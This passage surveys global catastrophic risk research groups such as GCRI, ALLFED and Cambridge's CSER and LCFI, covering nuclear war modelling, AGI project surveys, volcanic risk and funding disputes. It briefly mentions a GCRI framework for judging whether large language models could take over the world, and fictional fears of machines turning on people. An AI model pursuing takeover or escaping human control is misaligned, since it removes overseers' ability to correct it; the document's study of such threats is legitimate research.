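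GCRI's budget was about $350,000 a year by the end of 2022, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2022). GCRI counted nine new publications that year, but these included a book review, two forum posts and two short articles for general or policy readers, so cost per publication is a crude measure of efficiency.

Much of GCRI's work depends on people who have jobs or university places elsewhere. Since 2019 it has run a yearly open call for anyone who wants advice or a joint project, and applicants only have to send a short email. The call brought 96 inquiries in 2021. According to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), the staff spoke with 81 of these people, from 24 countries, and made 44 introductions to professional contacts. Some later wrote papers with GCRI, and GCRI named twelve collaborators fellows. All nine of that year's publications had several authors, many of them from outside the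 institute.

Staff have also held positions elsewhere. Barrett used posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to try to get catastrophic risks into the US government's guidance on managing AI risk. An institute this small can reach much further through shared staff and outside positions, but it can't count on keeping them.

### From a false alarm to a nuclear war

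GCRI's most detailed early study, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), modeled how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles in response.

They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities of the routes, which is accurate as long as those probabilities are small.

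The tree for inadvertent war has three main parts:

- Something sets off the warning system. A summary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions faulty computer chips, wild animals, a nuclear attack by terrorists, and research rockets such as the Norwegian one that alarmed Russia in 1995.
- The country's officers assess the signal. In the United States they do so in a series of emergency conferences, which bring in more senior people if the threat still looks real.
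- The leaders decide whether to launch before the supposed missiles arrive.

The model uses different data for periods of low and high tension between the two countries, so it also requires an estimate of how often crises occur. To calculate a yearly probability, Barrett and colleagues treated the events as Poisson processes, which occur at random but at a steady average rate. If war-causing false alarms occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 - e^(-r).

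To illustrate how the parts combine, suppose, using invented numbers, that each country has 100 alarms a year, that one in 50 still looks serious after a first assessment, and that one in 50 of those reaches the leaders as an apparent attack. Each country's leaders then face an apparent attack 100 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.04 times a year, or once every 25 years. If they would launch in one case out of ten, the launch rate is 0.004 a year for each country and 0.008 for the two combined. The chance of war in a given year is then about 0.8%.

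If leaders would launch only during a crisis, crises take up a twentieth of the time, and alarms are no more common during them, the rate falls twentyfold and the yearly chance is 0.04%. This drop comes from changing an assumption about how leaders would behave, with the same radars and satellites.

The model's median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If the yearly risk stayed the same for fifty years, the chance of at least one such war would be about 1% at the bottom of the range, 36% at the median and 97% at the top.

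The range is wide partly because governments keep most of the relevant records secret. In the paper's appendix, Barrett and colleagues note that there is little public data on how often either country has held its emergency conferences, and they cite American figures for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that the warning systems and launch procedures had been broadly the same since about 1975. There are no cases of the last step, the decision to launch.

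Multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainty. If each of three factors can vary sevenfold, their product is 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 times larger when all three are at their highest than when all three are at their lowest, which is close to the width of the published range.

The absence of an inadvertent war in the 37 years from 1975 doesn't narrow the range much. At 7% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 7%, so the highest figures look doubtful. But the chance would have been 72% at the median figure and 99% at the lowest, so the record is consistent with both.

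The model therefore can't show how large the risk is. It is better suited to comparing precautions, which was one of its purposes. If every route to war starts with a false alarm, halving the number of alarms roughly halves the risk, whether the true figure is 0.02% or 7%. But the number of wars prevented would be hundreds of times greater at the higher figure, and a government needs to know that number before it decides how much to spend. Even so, there were few alternatives. RAND, an American research organization, noted in a report on the same danger that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing it.

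Numbers like these are also easy to misreport. In December 2014 Baum spoke about the risk at an intergovernmental conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Two months later he posted a correction because, to his embarrassment, he had given the wrong numbers for his own research (Baum 2026, in *Updates*).

GCRI's next model, published by Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, was broader, covering 14 scenarios that included deliberate war as well as false alarms. They did not give a probability because that would have taken more detailed analysis than one paper allows. This seems reasonable given how wide the 2013 range was, but it leaves policymakers without the figure they are most likely to ask for.

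### Arguments with Oxford

GCRI also disputed some of the Oxford researchers' conclusions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to show that natural hazards are very unlikely to cause extinction. In a 2022 paper on six natural hazards, Baum argued that earlier theoretical work had understated the danger and that several of the hazards could pose a high ongoing risk.

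The two results are compatible because they concern different harms. Fossils show that no eruption or impact wiped out *Homo sapiens*. They provide little evidence about whether a society with power grids, world trade and eight billion people would survive such an event, since no such society existed for most of the period they cover. Anyone who defines the problem as extinction alone can therefore nearly ignore volcanoes, but they matter if the problem also includes the collapse of civilization.

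Baum raised the same issue in a review of Ord's *The Precipice*. He praised the book's scholarship but, according to GCRI's summary of the review, thought Ord was wrong to concentrate on only the most extreme scenarios, to believe so strongly that civilization would recover, and to quantify the risks as he did. Baum had himself published a figure for nuclear war, but it came from a fault tree, which lets a reader find the assumption that drives the result and change it, whereas Ord's numbers are mostly overall judgments.

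Whether climate change counts as a global catastrophic risk also depends on the definition. In a 2024 paper, Baum argued that it should count because its effects are uncertain, and that earlier studies had excluded it by defining such risks too narrowly. His argument justifies the classification but doesn't establish how likely a climate catastrophe is, and by the same reasoning many poorly understood dangers would qualify.

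### Counting the projects to build general AI

In 2017 GCRI published a survey of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. Researchers had theorized a lot about races between AGI developers but had little information about who the developers were. Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries on six continents.

McKenna Fitzgerald led a second survey in 2020. Her team collected data on each project's size, location, type of institution and goals, and on whether it published its code. They found more projects than in 2017. GCRI reports that the projects tended to be smaller and more geographically spread out, that fewer were open source, and that more were in private companies. More of them stated humanitarian goals, and fewer stated intellectual ones.

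Part of the increase probably came from the 2020 survey's improved search method, which covered the field more comprehensively. A wider search would also tend to find small and obscure projects, so the apparent shift toward smaller teams is weak evidence of a real change. Counting projects also gives a two-person company the same weight as a laboratory with hundreds of engineers, although the laboratory matters far more in any race. The surveys are now useful mainly as a record of the field before large language models dominated it.

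### Feeding people without sunlight

In 2015 and 2016, Baum also wrote papers with the engineer David Denkenberger and others on how to feed people if a catastrophe caused harvests to fail worldwide. Denkenberger went on to co-found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies food supplies after an event that blocks sunlight or disables infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Possible "resilient foods" include seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

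Even if these foods can be made, production has to grow fast enough to replace stored food before it runs out. Suppose that harvests stop completely, that the world has six months of food in storage, and that new foods supply 1% of what people need in the first month. If production doubles every month, the new foods supply 64% in the seventh month and everything from the eighth. Over the first seven months they provide 1.27 months of food, so stores have to cover the other 5.73 months, slightly less than the six months available.

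If production starts a month later, stores have to cover 6.73 months. They run out around the middle of the seventh month, about six weeks before the new foods can feed everyone. During those weeks people would have only a third to two-thirds of the food they need, unless everyone had eaten less from the start. A month saved by preparing tested designs and trained staff beforehand therefore reduces the stores needed by a month of food for the whole world. Construction speed can also be the main constraint in more realistic models. When ALLFED researchers modeled seaweed farming in tropical seas after a nuclear war, the limit was how fast people could build new farms rather than how fast seaweed would grow.

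This calculation leaves out politics. Stored food is unevenly distributed, and countries that have enough may ban exports. People who have lost their incomes may not be able to buy the food the factories make. ALLFED can show through engineering that mass starvation is avoidable in principle, but avoiding it would depend on trade and cooperation during a catastrophe, when both would be hardest to maintain.

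Baum studied isolation as another way to survive. With Vanessa Adams, he compared two places that had kept COVID-19 largely out during its first two years, China and Western Australia. Despite their different political systems, both had centralized authority, the ability to close themselves off, and a strong wish to do so. Because both cases were chosen for their success, they can't show that these traits are enough, since other places may have had them and failed.

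ALLFED depends on outside partners much as GCRI does. An ALLFED researcher led *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024), a statistical review of the field's publications, with co-authors at CSER, two German universities and a Dutch astronomy institute.

### Other audiences and other regions

Several other independent bodies try to reach people the large centers mostly don't. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, which the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, publishes reports by outside specialists for general readers. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) has chapters on climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Its authors include the climate scientist Johan Rockström and Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons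 of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The subjects differ from Oxford's. Two of the five chapters are about the environment, and AI appears as something armed forces might misuse, with no chapter on machines that escape human control. All the authors call for better global governance. This is unsurprising, since the foundation's purpose includes strengthening global governance, but it directs attention to treaties and institutions that individual technical projects can't replace.

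The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is based in Geneva, near the United Nations' European headquarters. Its location gives it regular access to diplomats, including those from countries with no research center of their own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Julia Chen of the Simon Institute as a contributor, alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba.

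The Odyssean Institute, a registered charity in Britain, has an unusual mix of purposes. Its *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025) lists research on the collapse of civilization, experiments with decision-making methods, and citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to deliberate on an issue. The assemblies respond to a common complaint about this field, that a few experts decide which risks everyone else should accept.

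Outside Latin America, where Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works, regional coverage is still limited. GCRI has tried to help on a small scale. In 2024, one of its three fellows was working to develop the field in Africa, and another was working on projects about peace and East Asia.

GCRI, the Global Challenges Foundation and the Simon Institute were all active in 2026.

### Freedom of topic and fragile income

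GCRI had no dean or university press office to answer to, so it could publish work that a university might find awkward. In 2015 Baum wrote a paper on "winter-safe deterrence", in which he considered whether countries could deter attacks without arsenals large enough to cause a nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities filled the sky. He suggested replacing large nuclear arsenals with other weapons, and his discussion of biological weapons provoked an argument. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* hosted a debate about the paper, and the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* shortlisted it for its annual prize.

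GCRI's donors limited this freedom more than any host did. Gordon Irlam, an individual donor, funded its AI projects every year from 2019 to 2022. He gave it $200,000 for 2022, about 57% of a year's budget. All nine publications GCRI reported in 2021 were about AI, although its mission was to work across the risks. It could still choose unfashionable questions within AI, such as the certification of AI companies and the moral standing of animals and ecosystems, but it had little money for other subjects.

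The rest of its income was no more secure. EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* reports that GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program, by June 2022. That total would cover about 15 months at the 2022 rate of spending. GCRI ended 2022 with enough reserves to last until early 2024. Without an endowment, it had to raise money again within about a year, which made a five-year project hard to plan.

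With so few staff, each departure also changed what the institute could do. The communications director, Robert de Neufville, left in December 2021. Fitzgerald and the ethicist Andrea Owe left about a year later, just after GCRI had announced that it might do much more to explain the risks to the public. With only its two founders remaining, GCRI had a "relatively quiet year" in 2023. Barrett then took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024 and had to step down as director of research.

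That left Baum as the only member of the core team. In the 2024 annual report of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he wrote that they had considered disbanding it. GCRI still produced five publications that year. One was a framework for judging whether large language models could take over the world, and the models of the time did not come close to meeting its criteria. But GCRI's advising program reached only 23 people, down from 81 three years earlier.

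GCRI moved to a new website in 2025, and Baum, its only staff member, kept publishing. He could evidently still draw on outside expertise, as GCRI had done before. In August 2026, he and four co-authors with backgrounds in military affairs and international security released a report on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk. It covers militaries' weapons, research, environmental damage and role in disaster relief.

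He has also used his freedom to question the kind of work GCRI was set up to do. Writing in *Greetings*, he argues that experts who give neutral technical advice directly to officials leave ordinary citizens out, so nobody is organized to resist when officials go wrong (Baum 2026). He now wants experts to help citizens campaign. His main example is the American movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War. He admits that public campaigns can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power.

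The proposal is difficult for GCRI in particular. Baum lists electing better politicians among the benefits of organizing, but GCRI calls itself nonpartisan and concluded in 2021 that it should remain so. Mobilizing citizens also takes many more people than writing a paper, so a one-person institute can study how movements succeed but would need to be much larger to build one.

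## Cambridge's two centers: existential risk from 2012 and the future of intelligence from 2016

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shared a taxi in Copenhagen and discussed the need for much more research on global catastrophic risk. They then met Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, whose book *Our Final Century* had covered the same dangers in 2003. The three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER (2021) dated its tenth anniversary from the taxi ride, which probably explains why its staff sometimes give 2011 as the founding year.

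### Three founders with three aims

Tallinn recalled that each founder had a different kind of center in mind. One wanted strong links to the British government, another wanted to give the subject more influence in the world, and the third wanted in-depth academic research. CSER has tried to do all three, including by working with Parliament. Tallinn also thought the field lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation, and that academics would not risk their careers on it until it had them. The Cambridge name helped with the field's reputation.

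Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's founding executive director. He also led research programs at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2011 to 2015, so he worked for both institutions during CSER's early years. A biography republished by Aging Analytics, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, credits him with securing CSER's funding and recruiting its researchers.

CSER took time to build its reputation. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, was one of its first postdoctoral researchers. In her first week, press articles appeared about "supermen saving the world" and a top ten of risks, and she worried that people would dismiss the center as a vanity project. By 2021 she thought the field had become much more serious. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that CSER had published five papers in Nature group journals within a few months, and that one of its papers had passed 500 citations. These are signs that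 other academics accepted the work, though they don't show that any risk fell.

Sundaram also said that CSER had changed how it dealt with scientists. Telling biologists they are a danger to humanity does not encourage them to cooperate, so CSER's staff tried to work with them on safety instead. This affected the staff's view of the risk. The speakers at the anniversary panel said that states had run the largest biological weapons programs and that bioterrorism had perhaps received too much attention over the previous twenty years. As of 2021, Sundaram thought it very unlikely that a single terrorist could kill large numbers of people with a pathogen, but she expected that this might change within 10 to 20 years as synthetic biology became easier.

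### How a local failure becomes a global one

CSER's researchers have often started by identifying which systems might fail, then asked what could cause the failure. Avin and colleagues state this method most clearly in their classification of catastrophes, which covers the system affected, how the harm spreads, and prevention.

They arranged the critical systems in levels. Physical conditions such as a stable climate are at the bottom, followed by cells, bodies and ecosystems, then human-built systems, including food supply, healthcare and utilities. Humans cannot live without the lower levels. The upper ones keep the population at its present size, so a long breakdown of electricity and water networks could kill a great many people without directly harming anyone's body.

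The failure of one region's crops or one country's power grid becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads it. Dust and toxins travel through air and water. Viruses, computer worms and ideas copy themselves, and they spread much faster through networks people have already built, such as the airline system or the internet. Instructions for making a pathogen at home could also spread this way, even if the people sharing them intend no harm.

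Avin and colleagues placed their eight scenarios in a grid, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other, and counted the scenarios in each cell. They then added six remedies to the same grid, including asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament, food production without sunlight and limits on the diffusion of risky technologies. The grid shows which weak points several dangers share and which remedies address them.

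The counts depend on the choice of scenarios. Three of the listed scenarios darken the sky, so producing food without sunlight gets a high count. Replacing two of them with different kinds of cyberattack would raise the count for digital resilience, even though the actual risks would be the same. The list includes AI only as a weapon and omits AI with its own goals, which concerned FHI.

Avin and colleagues left the third part, failures of prevention, out of the grid. Including it would have made the categories much finer. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor farm animals requires a different remedy from one caused by a laboratory leak, even though the virus may spread in the same way. They proposed that experts in each field fill in the details and keep them up to date, and conceded that even a complete grid could not rule out surprises.

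### Looking for what nobody has noticed yet

Horizon scans are one way to look for such surprises. Usually, each specialist in a group suggests a few little-known developments that could matter. The specialists score the combined list privately, meet to discuss it, and score it again. Private scoring makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway the group, and the meeting lets someone with relevant knowledge correct the others.

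CSER researchers led two scans of biological engineering, published in 2017 and 2020. Participants in the first reduced 70 possible issues to 20. The second had a more international group of 38 participants, and its final 20 issues ranged from crops for changing climates and the regulation of genomic data to the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain. Each scan produced a list of subjects worth watching, without probabilities. To judge the method, someone would have to count, years later, the important developments that the participants missed as well as those they caught.

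CSER also tried to track existing research. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that volunteers and a computer program build together. The researchers searched the Scopus database for terms such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Anyone could then log in to a website, read titles and abstracts in random order, and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant.

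By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had marked 2,313 of them as relevant. The volunteers agreed much more about what to leave out than about what to include. Two or more people had assessed 5,961 of the publications. At least one person marked 1,722 of these as relevant, but at least two people did so for only 628. On average, about as many people judged each of the 1,722 irrelevant as judged it relevant.

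Agreement was highest for biotechnology and above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and dangers from space. It was no better than average for war, ecosystem failure and volcanoes. Shackelford and colleagues warn that researchers might neglect a danger because it seems less typical of the field, though they note that the volunteers weren't a random sample. They also set a low threshold for a catastrophe, at about 10 million deaths, or roughly one person in 800. The definitions that start at a tenth of the world's population would require 80 times as many deaths.

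The program was a neural network that learned from the volunteers' decisions and predicted which of the remaining publications were relevant. Its designers had to balance two kinds of error. If the program selects generously, people have to read many irrelevant abstracts, and if it selects strictly, it misses papers that matter. There were 2,758 unread publications, of which perhaps 300 were relevant:

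| Setting | Abstracts left for people to read | Share of those that are relevant | Share of all relevant papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1,258 | 24% | 96% |
| Middle | 696 | 33% | 75% |
| Strict | 243 | 50% | 50% |

The generous setting cut the reading by a little over half and missed about one relevant paper in 25. It is useful for a monthly email of new research, but a reviewer who needs every study on a question still has to read the rest. Scopus also leaves out many books, including *Our Final Century*.

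Shackelford and colleagues hoped that TERRA would grow into a "Doomsday Database" containing all available evidence on how probable and how harmful each risk is. That would require extracting estimates from the papers, which is harder than finding them. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* lists monthly updates from June 2019 onward.

### Moderate eruptions in bad places

Lara Mani, a volcanologist at CSER, and two colleagues applied the study of critical systems to volcanic eruptions, which most researchers had judged by size alone. The Volcanic Explosivity Index rates eruptions from 0 to 8, and each step up means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Research on global catastrophes had concentrated on levels 7 and 8. In *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*, a reprint of a 2021 article, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024) argue that eruptions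 at levels 3 to 6 can also cause global damage if the volcano is close to something the world economy depends on.

They compare the eruptions of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 and Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in 2010. Pinatubo reached level 6 and cost about $740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull reached only level 4, about a hundredth of Pinatubo's size, but its ash drifted over Europe and closed the airspace. More than 100,000 flights were cancelled, according to PreventionWeb, and the world economy lost about $5 billion, nearly seven times the cost of Pinatubo.

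Mani and colleagues began with the narrow passages on shipping routes, then looked for places where trade routes, air routes, undersea cables or essential factories lie within reach of active volcanoes. They identified seven of these "pinch points":

- Northern Taiwan, where ash could stop production at TSMC, the maker of more than 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips.
- The border between China and North Korea, from which ash could reach some of the busiest air routes in the world.
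- The Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, which has at least 17 undersea cables.
- The Strait of Malacca, which carries about 40% of world trade.
- The Mediterranean, where a volcanic tsunami could damage cables and ports.
- The North Atlantic, where ash from Iceland could interrupt flights between London and New York.
- The Pacific Northwest of the United States, where melting ice on a volcano could send mudflows toward Seattle.

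The cables are the best documented case because an earthquake has already cut them. In 2006, an earthquake off Taiwan set off underwater landslides that broke nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. An eruption could cause the same kind of landslide.

The possible cost is less certain. Mani and colleagues cite models from another Cambridge center in which a level 6 eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, reduces world output by up to $7.63 trillion over five years. World output was close to $100 trillion a year when they wrote, so the loss comes to about 1.5% of five years' production. That would be a very bad recession, but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Mani and colleagues can call it a global catastrophic risk only because they use the term for any event that might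 damage human welfare on a global scale. They also do not estimate how likely an eruption is at any of the seven places.

The comparison of the two eruptions has a similar limit, because a ranking by money lost leaves out the hundreds of people Pinatubo killed. The argument is stronger as advice on prevention. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but companies can lay a cable along a second route and buy chips from more than one region. Both measures would also help after an earthquake or sabotage.

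### Climate change as a threat to everything else

CSER's researchers once doubted they could add much to the study of climate change, a very large field that long predated the center. They changed their minds after finding neglected questions. At the anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he wanted to know how climate change could make the world less safe, for example by leaving countries more exposed to other dangers. He argued that asking how it could kill everyone was a mistake.

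Rees recommended concentrating on extreme outcomes that have perhaps less than a 5% chance of happening but would do twenty times the damage of the most likely outcome. A 5% chance of such an outcome adds as much to the expected loss as the most likely outcome would if it were certain (0.05 × 20 = 1). Research that covers only the most likely amount of warming could therefore miss about half of the expected loss.

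In 2022 Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher, and ten co-authors turned this concern into a research program in "Climate Endgame", an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that scientists had studied warming of 3°C or more too little given its likelihood. They wanted research on whether climate change could drive mass extinctions, how it could cause deaths on a very large scale, how damage could spread through conflict and financial crises, and how to assess these together with other global dangers.

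The article's most striking figure was that the number of people living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C could rise from about 30 million to around two billion by 2070. Some of those places are in countries with nuclear weapons, so the heat could add to the nuclear danger, which climate models don't include. The two billion comes from a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, and it shows how bad things could get rather than what was expected. The article gives no probability that warming would lead to the collapse of civilization. It makes a good case for investigating the risk, but a government could not use it to decide how much to spend on climate change compared with pandemics.

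### "Democratising Risk"

Kemp had already criticized his own field. At the end of 2021, he and Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI, released *Democratising Risk*, which argued that the existing ways of studying existential risk were inadequate and might even increase the danger. Cremer and Kemp (2021) mainly criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the oldest and by far the most influential in the field.

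As Cremer and Kemp summarize it in a 2024 reprint, this approach defines an existential risk by the loss of a very large amount of value. The definition rests on three moral views: utilitarianism (the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being), transhumanism (people should use technology to go beyond human limits), and longtermism. Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not hold these views, although researchers who take this approach claim to be concerned with humanity as a whole.

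If humanity gave up industry and lived in farming villages for the next million years, Bostrom would classify this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may see nothing terrible in it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that nearly half of all children died in such societies, which most people would find terrible whatever their philosophy. That is a strong objection to the example, but it does not support Bostrom's definition, because it appeals to the suffering of children and not to the loss of a future in space.

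The choice of values also affects what researchers recommend. If giving up advanced technology counts as a catastrophe, a permanent halt to dangerous technologies looks almost as bad as the dangers themselves. Researchers then prefer differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective inventions relative to harmful ones. Cremer and Kemp thought researchers had dismissed bans and moratoriums too quickly, and asked why it should be easier to control the relative speed of many technologies across the world than to prohibit a few. Critics on the forum complained that Cremer and Kemp had left out the main opposing arguments. One is that a country or company that ignores a ban can gain an advantage over those that obey it, while a protective invention such as a better vaccine helps even if nobody else cooperates.

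They proposed more democracy, with many more people helping to decide which risks are acceptable. The usual objection is that people who don't exist yet cannot vote, so a decision by everyone alive could still be unfair to future generations. This is a real problem for any democracy, but it doesn't suggest that a few dozen researchers and their donors would represent future people better.

#### Money and self-censorship

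The second charge was that a few donors had too much influence. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. AI work received about 59% of the total, though some of that money went to AI risks that were not existential. FHI, where Cremer worked, had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

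Large grants alone don't show that donors influenced what researchers wrote. Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a forum post that accompanied the paper, offered other evidence. She reported that the published text was the 28th version, more than twenty people had reviewed it, and some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication. They feared that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Others thanked them privately but did not want to be named.

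Several funders replied in the same discussion. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, apologized for what the critics had gone through and offered to help fund more criticism. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, was also interested in funding critiques of popular ideas.

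These assurances have some value because the funders made them in public, where other people could hold them to their word. They don't settle the matter, because researchers may censor themselves without being threatened. A researcher on a two-year contract who depends on one donor has a reason to be careful even if the donor is entirely fair, since the researcher can't know that beforehand. However, the evidence comes from two people's account of private conversations, and Cremer acknowledged that she did not know whether the fears were justified.

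Some readers thought the hostility had a simpler cause, which was that the paper tried to cover too much and often gave one or two citations where it needed an argument. One wrote that funders may reasonably stop paying people who keep making bad arguments. Others objected that if almost all the money comes from people who share one view, those people also decide which arguments against it are bad.

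Cremer and Kemp wanted to break up large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and make grant decisions public. Breaking up the funding bodies would be hard to do without reducing total funding, because nobody can force a billionaire to give through several independent committees. The paper was not suppressed, and in 2024 SJ Beard, a CSER researcher, and Tom Hobson included it in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, directly before the classification by Avin and colleagues.

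### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In late 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a center on AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) opened in 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Some of CSER's people helped set it up, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the plan, and Price, who became academic director. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, became executive director.

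LCFI studies fewer technologies than CSER but a wider range of effects. If a city's software wrongly refuses people housing benefits, LCFI's researchers have a reason to study the error even though it threatens nobody's survival. The same error would matter to CSER only as a sign of some larger weakness. According to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*, LCFI had five programs on the nature and impact of AI, covering the short and long term.

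One of these programs, Kinds of Intelligence, compared machines with animals and humans. In 2019 its researchers ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tests taken from experiments on animal behavior. Competitors trained AI agents to find food in a simulated arena. A typical test checked whether an agent understood that food still exists after it rolls behind a wall. Competitors didn't see the tests beforehand, so an agent couldn't pass by memorizing the answers, and success was better evidence of a general ability. In a later comparison, children aged six to ten did about as well as the agents at simple navigation and clearly better when they had to take a detour or remember a hidden object. The agents were small learning systems built before today's large models, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI. Researchers testing AI still need to distinguish abilities from memorized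 answers.

Another program dealt with the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear:

- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their humanity in the process.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear that nobody will need them.
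- They hope that machines will fulfill their desires, and fear that people will then no longer want each other.
- They hope for power over their enemies, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

Each hope becomes a fear once people lose control. This matters for the study of existential risk because the story of the rebellious machine is far older than the technical arguments for it. The story's age is no evidence against the danger it describes, though a skeptic may conclude that researchers have dressed up an old myth. In practice, the public will interpret a warning about AI through stories they already know, whatever the speaker means by it.

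LCFI's work on design is the closest to present-day products, and it doesn't require a view on whether AI might end humanity. Dorian Peters, an associate director, also spends two days a week at Imperial, where she teaches engineers to apply the center's ideas. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023), she gives the example of an app that asks for personal information. Users can make a real choice if the app gives them a good reason for the request, but may feel tricked if it doesn't.

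Researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction have often accused each other of distracting from the real problem. In 2020 Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of LCFI argued that the usual division into near-term and long-term issues mixes up several questions: how advanced a technology is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, software that helps a government suppress its opponents already exists, but its effects could be extreme and last for generations. By that argument, much of LCFI's research on today's systems also bears on CSER's subject.

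Teaching has become a large part of LCFI's work. In 2023, its part-time master's course in AI ethics and society, part of what the university calls the first such degree in Britain, was entering its fourth year. The students included lawyers, journalists, artists, and staff from large technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. LCFI had also just started a second master's degree, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. These courses reach people who make decisions about AI in ordinary organizations and who would probably never read a research paper on extinction.

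### Two centers in one institute

In November 2023 Cambridge placed both centers in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose staff build AI systems. One of that center's projects helps people with severe motor disabilities type with their eyes. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. Cave, its first director, now shares the post with the computer scientist Anna Korhonen.

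CSER has had more trouble keeping a leader. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* lists a $1 million grant that funded a five-year director's post. CSER appointed Matthew Connelly, a Columbia University historian who had studied state secrecy and planetary threats (CSER, 2023). He started in July 2023, but by November 2024 he was leaving to become a vice dean at Columbia, less than a third of the way through the five years.

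The advertisement for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered a one-year job, full-time or part-time. Making the post permanent would depend on the success of CSER's new master's degree in global risk and resilience. CSER still had no guaranteed place at Cambridge more than a decade after its founding, and the new director would have to raise money and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

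S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became CSER's director in March 2025 and still held the post in mid-2026. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she works on nuclear war, climate change as a collective action problem, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Before becoming director, she had written with Avin about machine learning in nuclear weapons systems. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* lists an open course on nuclear weapons that she and her colleagues helped launch in May 2026. CSER has therefore kept at least part of its broad mandate under a director whose main subject is not AI.

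The institute as a whole focuses mostly on AI. In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* listed 53 people, including administrators, across the three centers. The list of academic staff had 27 names, at least a dozen of them at LCFI. CSER was still hiring, but its *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, an advertisement with an August 2026 deadline, offered another temporary contract.

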